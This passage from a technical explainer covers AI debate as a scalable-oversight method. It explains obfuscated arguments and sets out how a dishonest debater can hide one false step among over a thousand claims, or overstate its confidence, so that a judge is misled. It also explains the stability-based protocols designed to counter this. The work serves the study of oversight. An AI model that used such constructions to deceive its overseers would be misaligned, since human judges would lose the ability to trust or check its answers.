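A common precaution is to run the sampler from several starting points and compare the results. Here that would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't reliably give the right answer. If each coin were bent to land heads three times in four, two heads would be nine times as likely as two tails, and the posterior of C would be 0.892, but starting half the runs in each region and averaging them would still give 0.5.

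If Bob knows about both regions, he can prove that the run was too short. He names two starting points, and the judge secretly picks one of them uniformly at random. The judge runs the sampler from there and shows Bob only the final state. Bob then says which starting point the judge used. In the example, he looks at coin A and is right about 99.8% of the time. If the sampler had forgotten where it started, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) uses a test of this kind in its proofs.

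But Bob has to find the second region first. In a network built from a formula with 300 coins, he may have to find a satisfying throw very different from the ones the sampler has visited, which may be as hard as satisfiability itself. If Bob doesn't object, he may just have failed to find one.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also show that no general test is likely to fill this gap. The test they consider must distinguish samplers that are close to their long-run distribution after t steps from samplers that are still far from it after several times as many. It may give any answer for samplers in between. Even if the sampler is guaranteed to converge within a polynomial number of steps, making this distinction for all starting points is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Without the guarantee, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Debaters with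 unlimited computing power could therefore settle it, but no general method is known for debaters with limited power.

For some procedures, though, a theorem guarantees that a correct run gives a good answer. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice first supplies a solution and an argument for it, and the program checks both. She could use this to show that the network has low treewidth and then run the exact algorithm. For the 300 days of rain, a debate about the run would settle the posterior itself. If no probability in the network is extreme and there are only a few observations, she could use Dagum and Luby's sampler. A correct run would give an estimate within a known error, with a known chance of failure.

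Alice could also repair the sampler in the two-coin example by redrawing A and B together. It would then move between the regions about once every 50 sweeps, and a million sweeps would be plenty. To find that repair, someone has to understand why the original sampler got stuck, and checking individual steps doesn't reveal this.

If the two systems agreed beforehand on one procedure, including its starting point and random numbers, the debate therefore determines which of the two estimates, 0.71 or 0.58, that procedure produces. If each system instead ran its own procedure correctly, both can successfully defend their runs. The judge then still has to decide which procedure suits this network, because no known fast procedure suits every network.

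### The record has to be short enough to write

Checking a run this way requires that a person could check each step and that the computation is short enough for Alice to write out in full. A Gibbs sampler easily meets this requirement. If a program uses little memory, Alice can avoid writing the full record by using the halving method from the PSPACE debate, but both debaters still have to carry out all the steps.

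A trained AI model may not work in steps that can be checked. Given a network, it might output 0.71 because of patterns it learned from millions of examples. In principle, some longer computation with checkable steps gives the same answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that it should be only polynomially longer, because human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations. But even a polynomial increase can be too much. If the checkable version squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. It might also have to retrace what the model learned from its entire training data. Alice could save work by expanding only the steps that Bob disputes, but then she can make a false argument in which neither debater knows which step is wrong.

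## False arguments whose error neither debater can find

In a recursive debate, such as the counting debate, Alice leaves most of her argument unwritten and in each round expands only the subclaim that Bob disputes. Irving and colleagues argued that a single path chosen by strong debaters is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were best.

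Expanding only the disputed step can save a lot of work. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person can check a step only after Alice has broken it into 1,000 smaller ones. Doubly-efficient debate would require her to write out a million lines. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a two-level version in which Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she writes out only the 1,000 smaller steps behind it, for a total of 2,000 lines.

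But Bob may not know which step to dispute. When the record contained every elementary step, he could run the program himself and look for the first difference. The shorter record may include claims that neither debater can work out, and Alice can write "yes" or "no" for these when the truthful entry would be "I don't know". If one of 1,000 such entries is false, Bob may have to ask her to expand all of them, which would bring the record back to a million lines.

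### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who studied debate at OpenAI, ran into this problem while testing debates between people. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three other conditions hold:

- A small number of false steps makes the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a random search is unlikely to find any of them.
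- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being false.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because some honest arguments look the same. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true, but her argument is long and a single error would ruin it. A dishonest Bob replies that it must contain an error, though he can't say where. Unless Alice can convince the judge that Bob would have found a real error, the judge has little basis for deciding who is right. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. If Bob must point to an error to win, obfuscated arguments succeed, but if he only has to assert that one exists, he can defeat any long argument.

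### A number that nobody can factor

The standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge to codebreakers. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime.

Bob can show that she is wrong without knowing the factors. If $N$ is a prime that doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{N-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $N$. For $N = 91$ and $a = 2$, the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea. If $N$ is not prime, a random choice of $a$ reveals this at least three times in four, so the chance that twenty independent choices all fail is less than one in a trillion.

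Alice can still defend her claim. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5. She therefore only has to rule out the numbers from 2 to 9, and she splits them in two:

1. None of the numbers from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. None of the numbers from 6 to 9 divides 91.

Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false. For 91 he can quickly find the 7, but for RSA-2048 the possible factors run up to about $10^{308}$. Alice splits this range at a point X, chosen so that a factor seems equally likely on either side, and claims that there is none below X and none above it. If Bob could reliably tell which half was false, he could repeat this about a thousand times and find the factor, so choosing correctly is as hard as factoring. If he guesses, the debate almost certainly ends at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge does the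 division and Alice wins.

Factoring has advanced recently, but not nearly enough to help Bob. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring an 896-bit challenge number with Anthropic's Claude on September 19, 2026. This was the second record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). RSA-2048 has 2,048 bits, and *Is RSA broken?*, a page that tracks these records, still listed it as unbroken on December 1. By the page's rough extrapolation, factoring RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

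Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in a real debate. Alice can reply that Bob's proof of the primality test must contain a mistake that she can't locate, but because that proof is short, Bob can argue that a mistake in it would be easier to find than a factor. The example is mainly useful because it shows so clearly that both debaters can know a conclusion is false without being able to find the false step.

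### How to hide one false step among many

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems to have an even chance of being true. She then argues for F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her two claims must be false. To tell which one, the debaters would have to find out whether A is true.

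She can split each claim again in a similar way. To defend "A", she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". To defend "if A, then F", which we can call G, she does the same with a third statement C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false:

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
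| A is true, C is true | If C, then G |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then G), then G |

If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each of the four claims has a 1/4 chance of being the false one. Every further round of splitting halves that chance. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims at the ends of the branches, and only one is false. A judge would have to check 973 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that Bob can do no better than guess at random, and that ways around the problem are being actively researched.

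A debater in an ordinary argument would choose less artificial statements. Barnes and Christiano suggest a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, and similar to what an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each part in the same way. Before long, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

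### The physics debates

The work that led to this finding began in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people who understood a physics question argue for different answers before a judge who found the question confusing. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little calculation. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

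Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. One used "the iceberg" inconsistently, sometimes including the air in the bubble and sometimes not.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Debaters could also question a copy of their opponent that had seen only the earlier part of the debate. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen only that part could stand in for the copy.

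Good judges were also hard to find, because workers recruited online often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano eventually accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful judges who would still find the debate questions hard.

The new rules helped with evasion and ambiguity but not with obfuscation. Barnes argued both sides of one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to go equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

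By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published trees of such arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than to check every claim.

The honest trees that Barnes and Christiano published for comparison were also large. Two already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree expanded. The biggest disagreement at any leaf was between a probability of roughly 100% and one of 96%. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

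This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes's team reported no win rates, and Barnes told Filan (2021) that they had "eyeballed" the arguments and had not robustly shown that the strategy works. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues read the results more strongly, as a sign that training may tend to push debaters toward obfuscation in some settings. The logic construction proves that such arguments exist, but the experiments don't show how often a trained debater would find one that convinces a judge.

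The same reader proposed letting the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion might rest on a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that this approach gets messy. Such a feeling is hard to defend to a layperson. An AI system may likewise trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that the system could in principle state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and let its opponent challenge either number, but that neither debater would remember the results in enough detail to know which number was wrong.

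### What polynomial-time debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie, and he sends Arthur a single message of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may make random choices. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur can check messages in such a way that

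- when the answer is "yes", some message leads him to accept with probability at least 2/3;
- when the answer is "no", every message leads him to accept with probability at most 1/3.

NP is the special case in which Arthur makes no random choices and no mistakes.

The reasoning behind the limit is informal. If the judge can't rely on Bob to find the flaw in a huge argument, the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full. Alice can then send it in one message, and a model trained to imitate a human can look for errors, so recursion no longer extends what the judge can verify. Barnes and Christiano had hoped for far more, because debate between computationally unlimited debaters, with questions to earlier copies of a debater, reaches NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

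This is a severe limit for disputes about posteriors. Deciding whether a posterior is above 0.645 is in general as hard as counting, while MA lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If MA contained the problem, the hierarchy would collapse to its lowest few levels, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Disputes about easy networks can still be settled, since Alice can write out the full calculation for 300 days of rain.

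Barnes and Christiano think the limit matters outside complexity theory too. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check step by step. Amplification has an equivalent problem when a person splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

### Scoring probabilities

The honest debater can often offer only a probability, so the rules have to reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge checks the claim and awards the win to whoever gave the true outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training debaters to win under this rule would therefore teach them to overstate their confidence.

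Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the highest expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what turned out to be the case. If the claim is true, the honest debater scores about 0.02 less than the dishonest one. If it is false, the honest debater scores $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.3$ more. The honest debater's average advantage is

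$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086.$$

But an obfuscated argument can make this advantage tiny. Suppose there are 1,024 leaves and one is false. Alice gives each leaf a 99.999% chance of being true, which makes her whole argument look about 99% certain. Bob gives each leaf the accurate chance, 1,023 in 1,024. If the judge checks a random leaf, Bob's average advantage is only about 0.0035 points, because he gains about 4.6 points on the false leaf but scores slightly less than Alice on every other leaf. A judge who mistakenly rejects one true leaf in a hundred would give Bob the same gain about ten times as often as the real error does, and would do so even if Alice's argument were sound.

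Another repair deals with claims that depend on each other. Suppose Alice makes two claims, and Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which. If he gives each a 50% chance, the judge might multiply the numbers and conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. Under the revised rules, Bob states the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true. He says 50% and then 0%, which correctly implies that the claims can't both be true.

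This makes Bob's position consistent without helping him find the error. Suppose the debaters can't divide 91 by anything, but know from the test that one of the numbers from 2 to 9 divides it. Alice claims, for each of the eight numbers, that it does not divide 91. Bob gives "2 does not divide 91" a probability of 7/8. He then gives "3 does not" a probability of 6/7 on the assumption that 2 doesn't, and so on. He gives "9 does not" a probability of 0, because if none of the others divides 91, then 9 must. His reasoning is correct, but if the judge divides 91 by 9, the remainder is 1, and Bob appears to have been certain of something false. To treat him fairly, the judge would first have to check his assumption about the other seven numbers, which is the exhaustive search that debate was supposed to avoid.

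### An opponent who can only estimate

In the counting debate, Bob could win because he knew the true count of every part. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only over small ranges and have to estimate over larger ones. The errors in these estimates average zero and are smaller for smaller ranges. But both debaters know the exact total for one large range.

Alice claims a total count that is too high by k. She estimates the count in each half, subtracts the sum of her estimates from the total she claimed, and adds half of the difference to each estimate. On average, each half is now too high by k/2. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he has to pick a half at random, and Alice repeats the procedure on it. The excess shrinks with each round, as the gap between two probabilities can.

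A wrong count is off by at least one, so eventually most of the small ranges contain no error. If k is 8 and the estimates are accurate enough, Bob has roughly one chance in 131,000 of ending at a range with an error after twenty rounds of guessing. By then the ranges are small enough to count exactly, but nearly all of Alice's claims about them are true.

The same thing can happen in a dispute about a posterior. Suppose we throw 300 coins, and each bracket of a formula lists three coins that must not all land the same way. Turning over every coin in a satisfying throw gives another satisfying throw, so any one coin, y, is heads in exactly half of the satisfying throws, and its posterior probability of heads is 1/2. Suppose Alice claims this probability is 0.58 and states how many satisfying throws have y heads and how many have y tails. Bob knows that the two counts should be equal, so at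 least one is wrong, but he may have no idea what the right count is.

In this case Bob can explain the symmetry to the judge and win. If he believed the posterior was 1/2 only because his sampler had worked well on thousands of similar networks, he would have no short argument to give. Alice's argument would be just as hard to refute if she had sincerely estimated 0.58 and divided the error among many plausible counts.

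### Challenges with related problems

Giving Bob more computing time helps in some cases. For tasks such as finding the best option, one suggestion in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is to check whether the verdict depends on which debater gets more resources. A debater with an extra hour might find a better option, but most likely wouldn't find a factor of RSA-2048.

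The post also proposes letting Bob show that Alice can't solve the kind of subproblem her argument relies on. In the factoring example, he secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He asks the copy which interval contains a factor. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes, so if the copy claims that no interval does, he can prove it wrong and win.

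This requires Bob to create problems together with their answers, and Alice must not be able to tell these problems from the ones that arise in real debates. Bob can do something similar with logical formulas by choosing a throw first and then placing the "not"s so that the throw satisfies every bracket. He then knows one satisfying throw, but not how many others there are, which he would need to know in a dispute about a posterior.

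For some problems, even creating one example with a known answer is hard. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output that is easy to compute but hard to control. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can create an example by picking an input and computing its output. But if the output has to be a fixed value, such as all zeros, he has to search for a suitable input like everyone else.

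The post also considers limiting debate to families of problems in which Bob could always create examples. For instance, a family that included one problem would also have to include the problem with the opposite test for a solution. Bob could then pick any candidate solution and use whichever test it passed. But this would pair easy problems with very hard ones. It is easy to find out whether a road network has a route of at most a certain length, but NP-hard to find out whether it has a longer one that never visits the same place twice. Debaters with limited computing power can't be expected to solve both.

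A reader raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy of Alice could just answer "I don't know". That answer would count against her only if Bob's problem was about as hard as the one in the debate. The respondent conceded that nobody yet knew how to define this similarity in a way that would make the protocol work.

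## Arguments that do not hinge on a single step

An obfuscated argument works because one false step among 1,024 is enough to support a false conclusion, and a few random checks will probably miss it. If a false conclusion needed hundreds of false steps, random checks would soon find one, even if neither debater knew where the errors were. Two of the recent debate protocols therefore require Alice to give an argument that doesn't depend on any small group of subclaims.

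### How many reversals undo a conclusion

Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 30 equally weighted reports support it. Alice says that 20 of them do, which gives her argument 20 subclaims, one for each report. If the overall claim is false, at most 15 reports really support it, so at least five of her subclaims must be wrong. A subclaim picked at random is then wrong at least a quarter of the time. The stability of this argument, ρ, is 20/5 = 4.

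Now suppose a bridge is safe only if it meets ten conditions, and Alice says it meets them all. If even one of these subclaims is false, so is her conclusion. Checking one subclaim at random has a one in ten chance of finding the error, so ρ is 10, where a higher ρ means a more fragile argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if randomly reversing the correct answers to its subclaims, each with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the reversals are correlated. Reversing a random five of the 20 supporting reports changes each answer with probability 1/4 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ must be at least 4.

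The definition is demanding because it covers errors "in any pattern". If each of the 20 reports had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, five or more would be wrong only about once in 400 cases. But suppose that one time in five, a faulty instrument ruins five of the reports, chosen at random. Each report still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails 20% of the time, which equals ρε. The definition has to cover the worst pattern because a dishonest debater can arrange errors in whatever pattern is most useful.

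An earlier version of the definition used conditional probabilities, and the main theorem that relied on it contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the paper.

### The same number as a linear program

Complexity theorists already had a name for this quantity, fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose joint reversal changes the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight $w_B$ of at least zero, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

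$$\max \sum_B w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \text{ containing } i} w_B \le 1 \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

For the bridge, each condition is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1, so the total weight is 10. For the reports, any five of the 20 supporting reports form a sensitive block. There are 15,504 such blocks, and each report belongs to 3,876 of them. If each block has weight 1/3,876, the total weight is 4.

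A second linear program puts weights on the subclaims. Every sensitive block must contain subclaims with a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to use as little weight as possible:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

A weight of 1/5 on each of the 20 supporting reports satisfies this, and the total is again 4. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes one program as packing the blocks and the other as hitting them. Linear programming duality guarantees that both have the same optimum.

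Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated at the correct answers, is at most ρ. This holds because a random pattern of reversals assigns a probability to each block, and dividing those probabilities by ε gives weights for the first program.

### A critic who picks at random

The protocol of Li and colleagues uses the weights $t_i$ to tell Bob what to challenge. The parties first agree on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. Alice then answers the main question, and each round goes as follows:

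1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn her answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the second linear program for her answers. If the total weight exceeds the limit, her argument is too fragile and she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

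After d rounds, the judge answers the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Let B be the set of subclaims that she answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because the rule turns correct answers into a correct conclusion. Reversing her answers in B would make them all correct and so change the conclusion, which means that B is a sensitive block. Its weight is therefore at least 1, while all the weights together come to at most ρ. Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and then Alice is defending a false answer again. This holds in every round, however she splits the claims, so the judge catches her with probability at least

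$$\frac{1}{\rho^d}.$$

That can be a small number, so the judge has to run the debate many times. With three rounds and ρ = 4, each debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64, and 293 debates give a 99% chance of catching it at least once. With ρ = 10 the same assurance takes 4,603 debates. The size of a majority matters a lot:

| Argument in each round | Reversals needed | ρ | Debates for 99% at depth 3 |
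|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 reports | 15 | 2 | 35 |
| 25 of 30 reports | 10 | 2.5 | 70 |
| 20 of 30 reports | 5 | 4 | 293 |
| 18 of 30 reports | 3 | 6 | 993 |
| 16 of 30 reports | 1 | 16 | about 18,900 |
| All of ten conditions | 1 | 10 | 4,603 |

Three rounds of splitting into 30 reports produce 27,000 final claims, so 293 debates save a lot of work. If each split is into ten conditions instead, there are only 1,000 final claims, and a judge would do better to check them all.

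Here Bob needs only the rule, Alice's answers and a source of random numbers, so a short program could play his part. He never has to know which subclaim is false, whereas he needed the true count of every part in the counting debate and a factor in the factoring example. The rule does have to be simple, because if it were itself a formula with 300 coins, finding its sensitive blocks could be as hard as satisfiability.

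Alice has a harder job than Bob because, to be sure of winning with a correct answer, she must find a stable way to split every claim that comes up and know the answers to all the resulting subclaims. If she can do both, she wins every debate whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues point out that honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, regardless of the other's strategy. A related protocol in which the critic gives probabilities guarantees correct answers only on average.

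The limit on ρ applies only to the answers that actually come up. Majority voting, for example, is stable at 20 votes of 30 but fragile at 16. A rule that was stable for every possible set of answers would hardly need a critic, because a judge could always work out the conclusion from a number of subclaims no larger than some fixed power of ρ. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2010) collects the results that imply this.

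### Why about ρ^d questions are unavoidable

Li and colleagues also show that no cleverer protocol of this kind could do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims and may question Alice freely. The checker can find out whether a final claim is true only by asking the judge's oracle. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then a checker who asks m questions can tell a true conclusion from some false one with an advantage of at most

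$$m\,\rho^{-d}.$$

To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ questions. At depth 3 that is 63 for the reports and 980 for the bridge. The bridge has 1,000 final claims, so the checker has to ask about nearly all of them.

The example of Alice's reports shows why. Alice could say the same things in two different worlds. In the first, everything she says is true. In the second, a random five of her 20 reports are false, a random five of the 20 subclaims behind each false report are false, and so on down to the final claims. Each final claim in the second world then has at most a 1/64 chance of being false. The checker can't tell the two worlds apart until it asks about a false final claim, and with m questions it has at most an m/64 chance of finding one.

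The bound's assumptions leave several ways around it. One assumption is that each final claim depends on a different question. If all ten bridge conditions depended on whether one bolt was sound, a single answer would settle them all.

It counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. It is consistent with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits, because debaters with unlimited computing power already know where the false subclaims are. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment even for the tree with 27,000 final claims, but Alice must write out the whole tree and Bob must go through it.

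### Proofs without a critic

One of Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols requires a similar condition, called robustness, which means that the result must hold even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Alice runs the whole computation and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers, which stops her from changing them later. She then proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that those answers lead to her conclusion. Finally, the judge picks 2/ε question-answer pairs at random, and Alice must reveal them so that the judge can check them against the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that every check misses them is at most $e^{-2}$, about 14%. Repeating the protocol lowers this probability.

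This is consistent with the lower bound. In the tree of reports, a false conclusion requires at least 125 wrong answers among the 27,000, or one in 216. Finding one with 99% probability takes 993 uniform random checks, compared with 293 for Bob's weighted choice, which ignores reports that Alice never relied on. Li and colleagues note that robustness is the special case of low sensitivity in which uniform checking is good enough. But the method of Chen and colleagues needs no second AI system, and it works for a computation in which later questions depend on earlier answers. However, it requires Alice to carry out the entire computation and everyone to agree on the program beforehand, and the guarantee holds only if Alice lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

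When the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, their other protocol avoids the bound and needs only one oracle question, however fragile the computation is. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, learns the value of both polynomials there, and uses the oracle question to check whether they match. As in sum-check, a single false answer changes the answer polynomial almost everywhere, so one random point is almost certain to reveal it.

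The oracle has to answer at points that don't correspond to any real question, which again rules out a human judge. Chen and colleagues show that this can work for a database, which has a standard extension to such points. However, the extension's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database.

### Which posteriors have stable arguments

The simplest claim about a belief network is that F has a probability above zero, which is true if at least one of the $2^n$ throws satisfies F. If Alice correctly claims this, she can name such a throw, Bob puts all his weight on it, and the judge tests it, so the sensitivity is 1. If she correctly claims that no throw satisfies F, reversing any one of her $2^n$ answers would overturn the conclusion, so the sensitivity is $2^n$. Splitting on one coin at a time doesn't help, because it takes n rounds with a ρ of 2 each.

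The lower bound covers only checkers who treat F as a black box. A checker who reads F can sometimes see at once that no assignment satisfies it, for example when F requires both x and "not x". But a short proof of this kind doesn't seem to exist for every unsatisfiable formula.

Next, suppose there is no evidence and Alice claims that a variable has a probability above some threshold τ. If its true probability is p, the claim holds in a share p of equally likely throws, and it takes a share p − τ of wrong answers to undo her conclusion. Therefore

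$$\rho = \frac{p}{p-\tau}.$$

In the dispute between 0.71 and 0.58, the threshold is the midpoint, 0.645. If the true value is 0.75, ρ is about 7. If it is 0.65, ρ is 130, but then the two estimates are almost equally far off, so little depends on the verdict. Bob's strategy amounts to drawing random throws in which Alice says the claim holds. An ordinary sampler can already settle the same claims without debate.

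Evidence changes this badly. In the three-coin example, Alice claims that y is more likely heads than tails, because three satisfying throws have y heads and only one has y tails. She could be wrong about the three heads throws, or about the three tails throws that she says fail F. Any two errors among these six answers would undo the majority, so ρ is 3. For a longer formula with the same posterior of 3/4, where F has a probability of π, the same calculation gives

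$$\rho = 1 + \frac{1}{\pi}.$$

When the evidence has probability $2^{-40}$, ρ is about 1.1 trillion. As the evidence becomes less probable, the argument becomes more fragile at the same rate as the crude sampler slows down.

A different way of splitting the claim might be more stable, and Alice needs only one that works. Random parity conditions, as in the test of Goldwasser and Sipser, give a good argument that at least $2^{260}$ throws satisfy a formula. At least a third of the tests should succeed, and the judge requires 7/24 to succeed, so ρ is about 8. Each successful test contributes a factor of only 1, because Alice can produce the throw. So a claim can have a stable argument even when finding it is an NP problem.

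A posterior also depends on the number of throws on the other side. To show that this number is small, Alice would have to argue that most tests have no solution, and each of those claims has a sensitivity of $2^n$ when the judge can only test throws. The method of rival estimates avoided this by having Bob look for throws that support his own side, but a critic who only picks subclaims at random doesn't look for them.

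The stability theorems cover only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a judge could check in full, given enough time. Stability can reduce the work from $q^d$ checks, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, to about $\rho^d$, but it can't create a proof where none exists. Short proofs for posteriors in general would again collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

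Some posteriors that are easy to compute seem to have only fragile arguments. In the example of the 300 days of rain, an error in any of the 299 tables can make the answer wrong. This fragility is harmless because the whole calculation is short enough to write out.

The clearest stable cases have many separate pieces of evidence that each move the odds a little. Suppose 30 test results are independent given whether a claim is true, and each doubles or halves the odds in its favour. Starting from even odds, 20 results for the claim and 10 against give odds of 1,024 to 1. How stable the conclusion is depends on how much Alice wants to conclude:

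| Alice's claim | Reversals that undo it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Posterior above 0.99 | 2 | 10 |
| Posterior above 0.999 | 1 | 20 |

Combining the evidence in this network takes only 30 multiplications. Finding out whether each test was sound is harder, and debate could help with this because Alice can split "this test was sound" into further subclaims. Nobody has classified the posteriors that have stable arguments. Judging by these cases, most posteriors that can be defended in both directions come from networks on which inference was already easy. Stability helps much more with disputes about the quality of evidence than with disputes about a difficult calculation.

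### How much suspicion fragile arguments deserve

Li and colleagues consider the limit on ρ natural, because people should be "very suspicious" of arguments that combine imprecise human judgments and yet depend on each one. They are right about judgments of that kind. Suppose people misjudge 1% of final claims, and always the same ones, so that asking more people doesn't help. A true conclusion that depends on every one of 1,000 final claims will then almost certainly fail, even if the judge checks them all. In the tree of reports, the conclusion rests on 8,000 final claims, and at least 125 of them must be misjudged to overturn it, so errors in any 1% of them, or 80 claims, are too few.

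The protocol tolerates errors less well than the argument does, because it assumes a judge who is always right. If the judge had a 1% error rate, an honest Alice would probably lose at least one of 293 debates. A real judge would have to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater would be expected to lose.

The rule rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct. A long mathematical proof depends on every step, as do an exact calculation of a posterior, a chain of custody, and a security review in which one open port is enough for an attacker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that giving no answer in unstable cases doesn't make a protocol give false answers, but does make it of little use if such cases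 are common. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, the judge must remember that when Alice loses for fragility, her loss is no evidence that her answer was wrong.

Barnes, who had run the physics debates, was more doubtful. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving presented a protocol that relied on an earlier definition of stability. Barnes commented that this definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. The corrected definition is less strict and lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the computation required then grows as $\rho^d$. Barnes also thought the work shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Some honest arguments are large and unstable, yet the debaters understand the subject well enough to spot a bad step quickly. Barnes would like a protocol that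 accepts those arguments and rejects the ones where nobody could find the mistake, but a critic who picks at random makes no use of the debaters' understanding.

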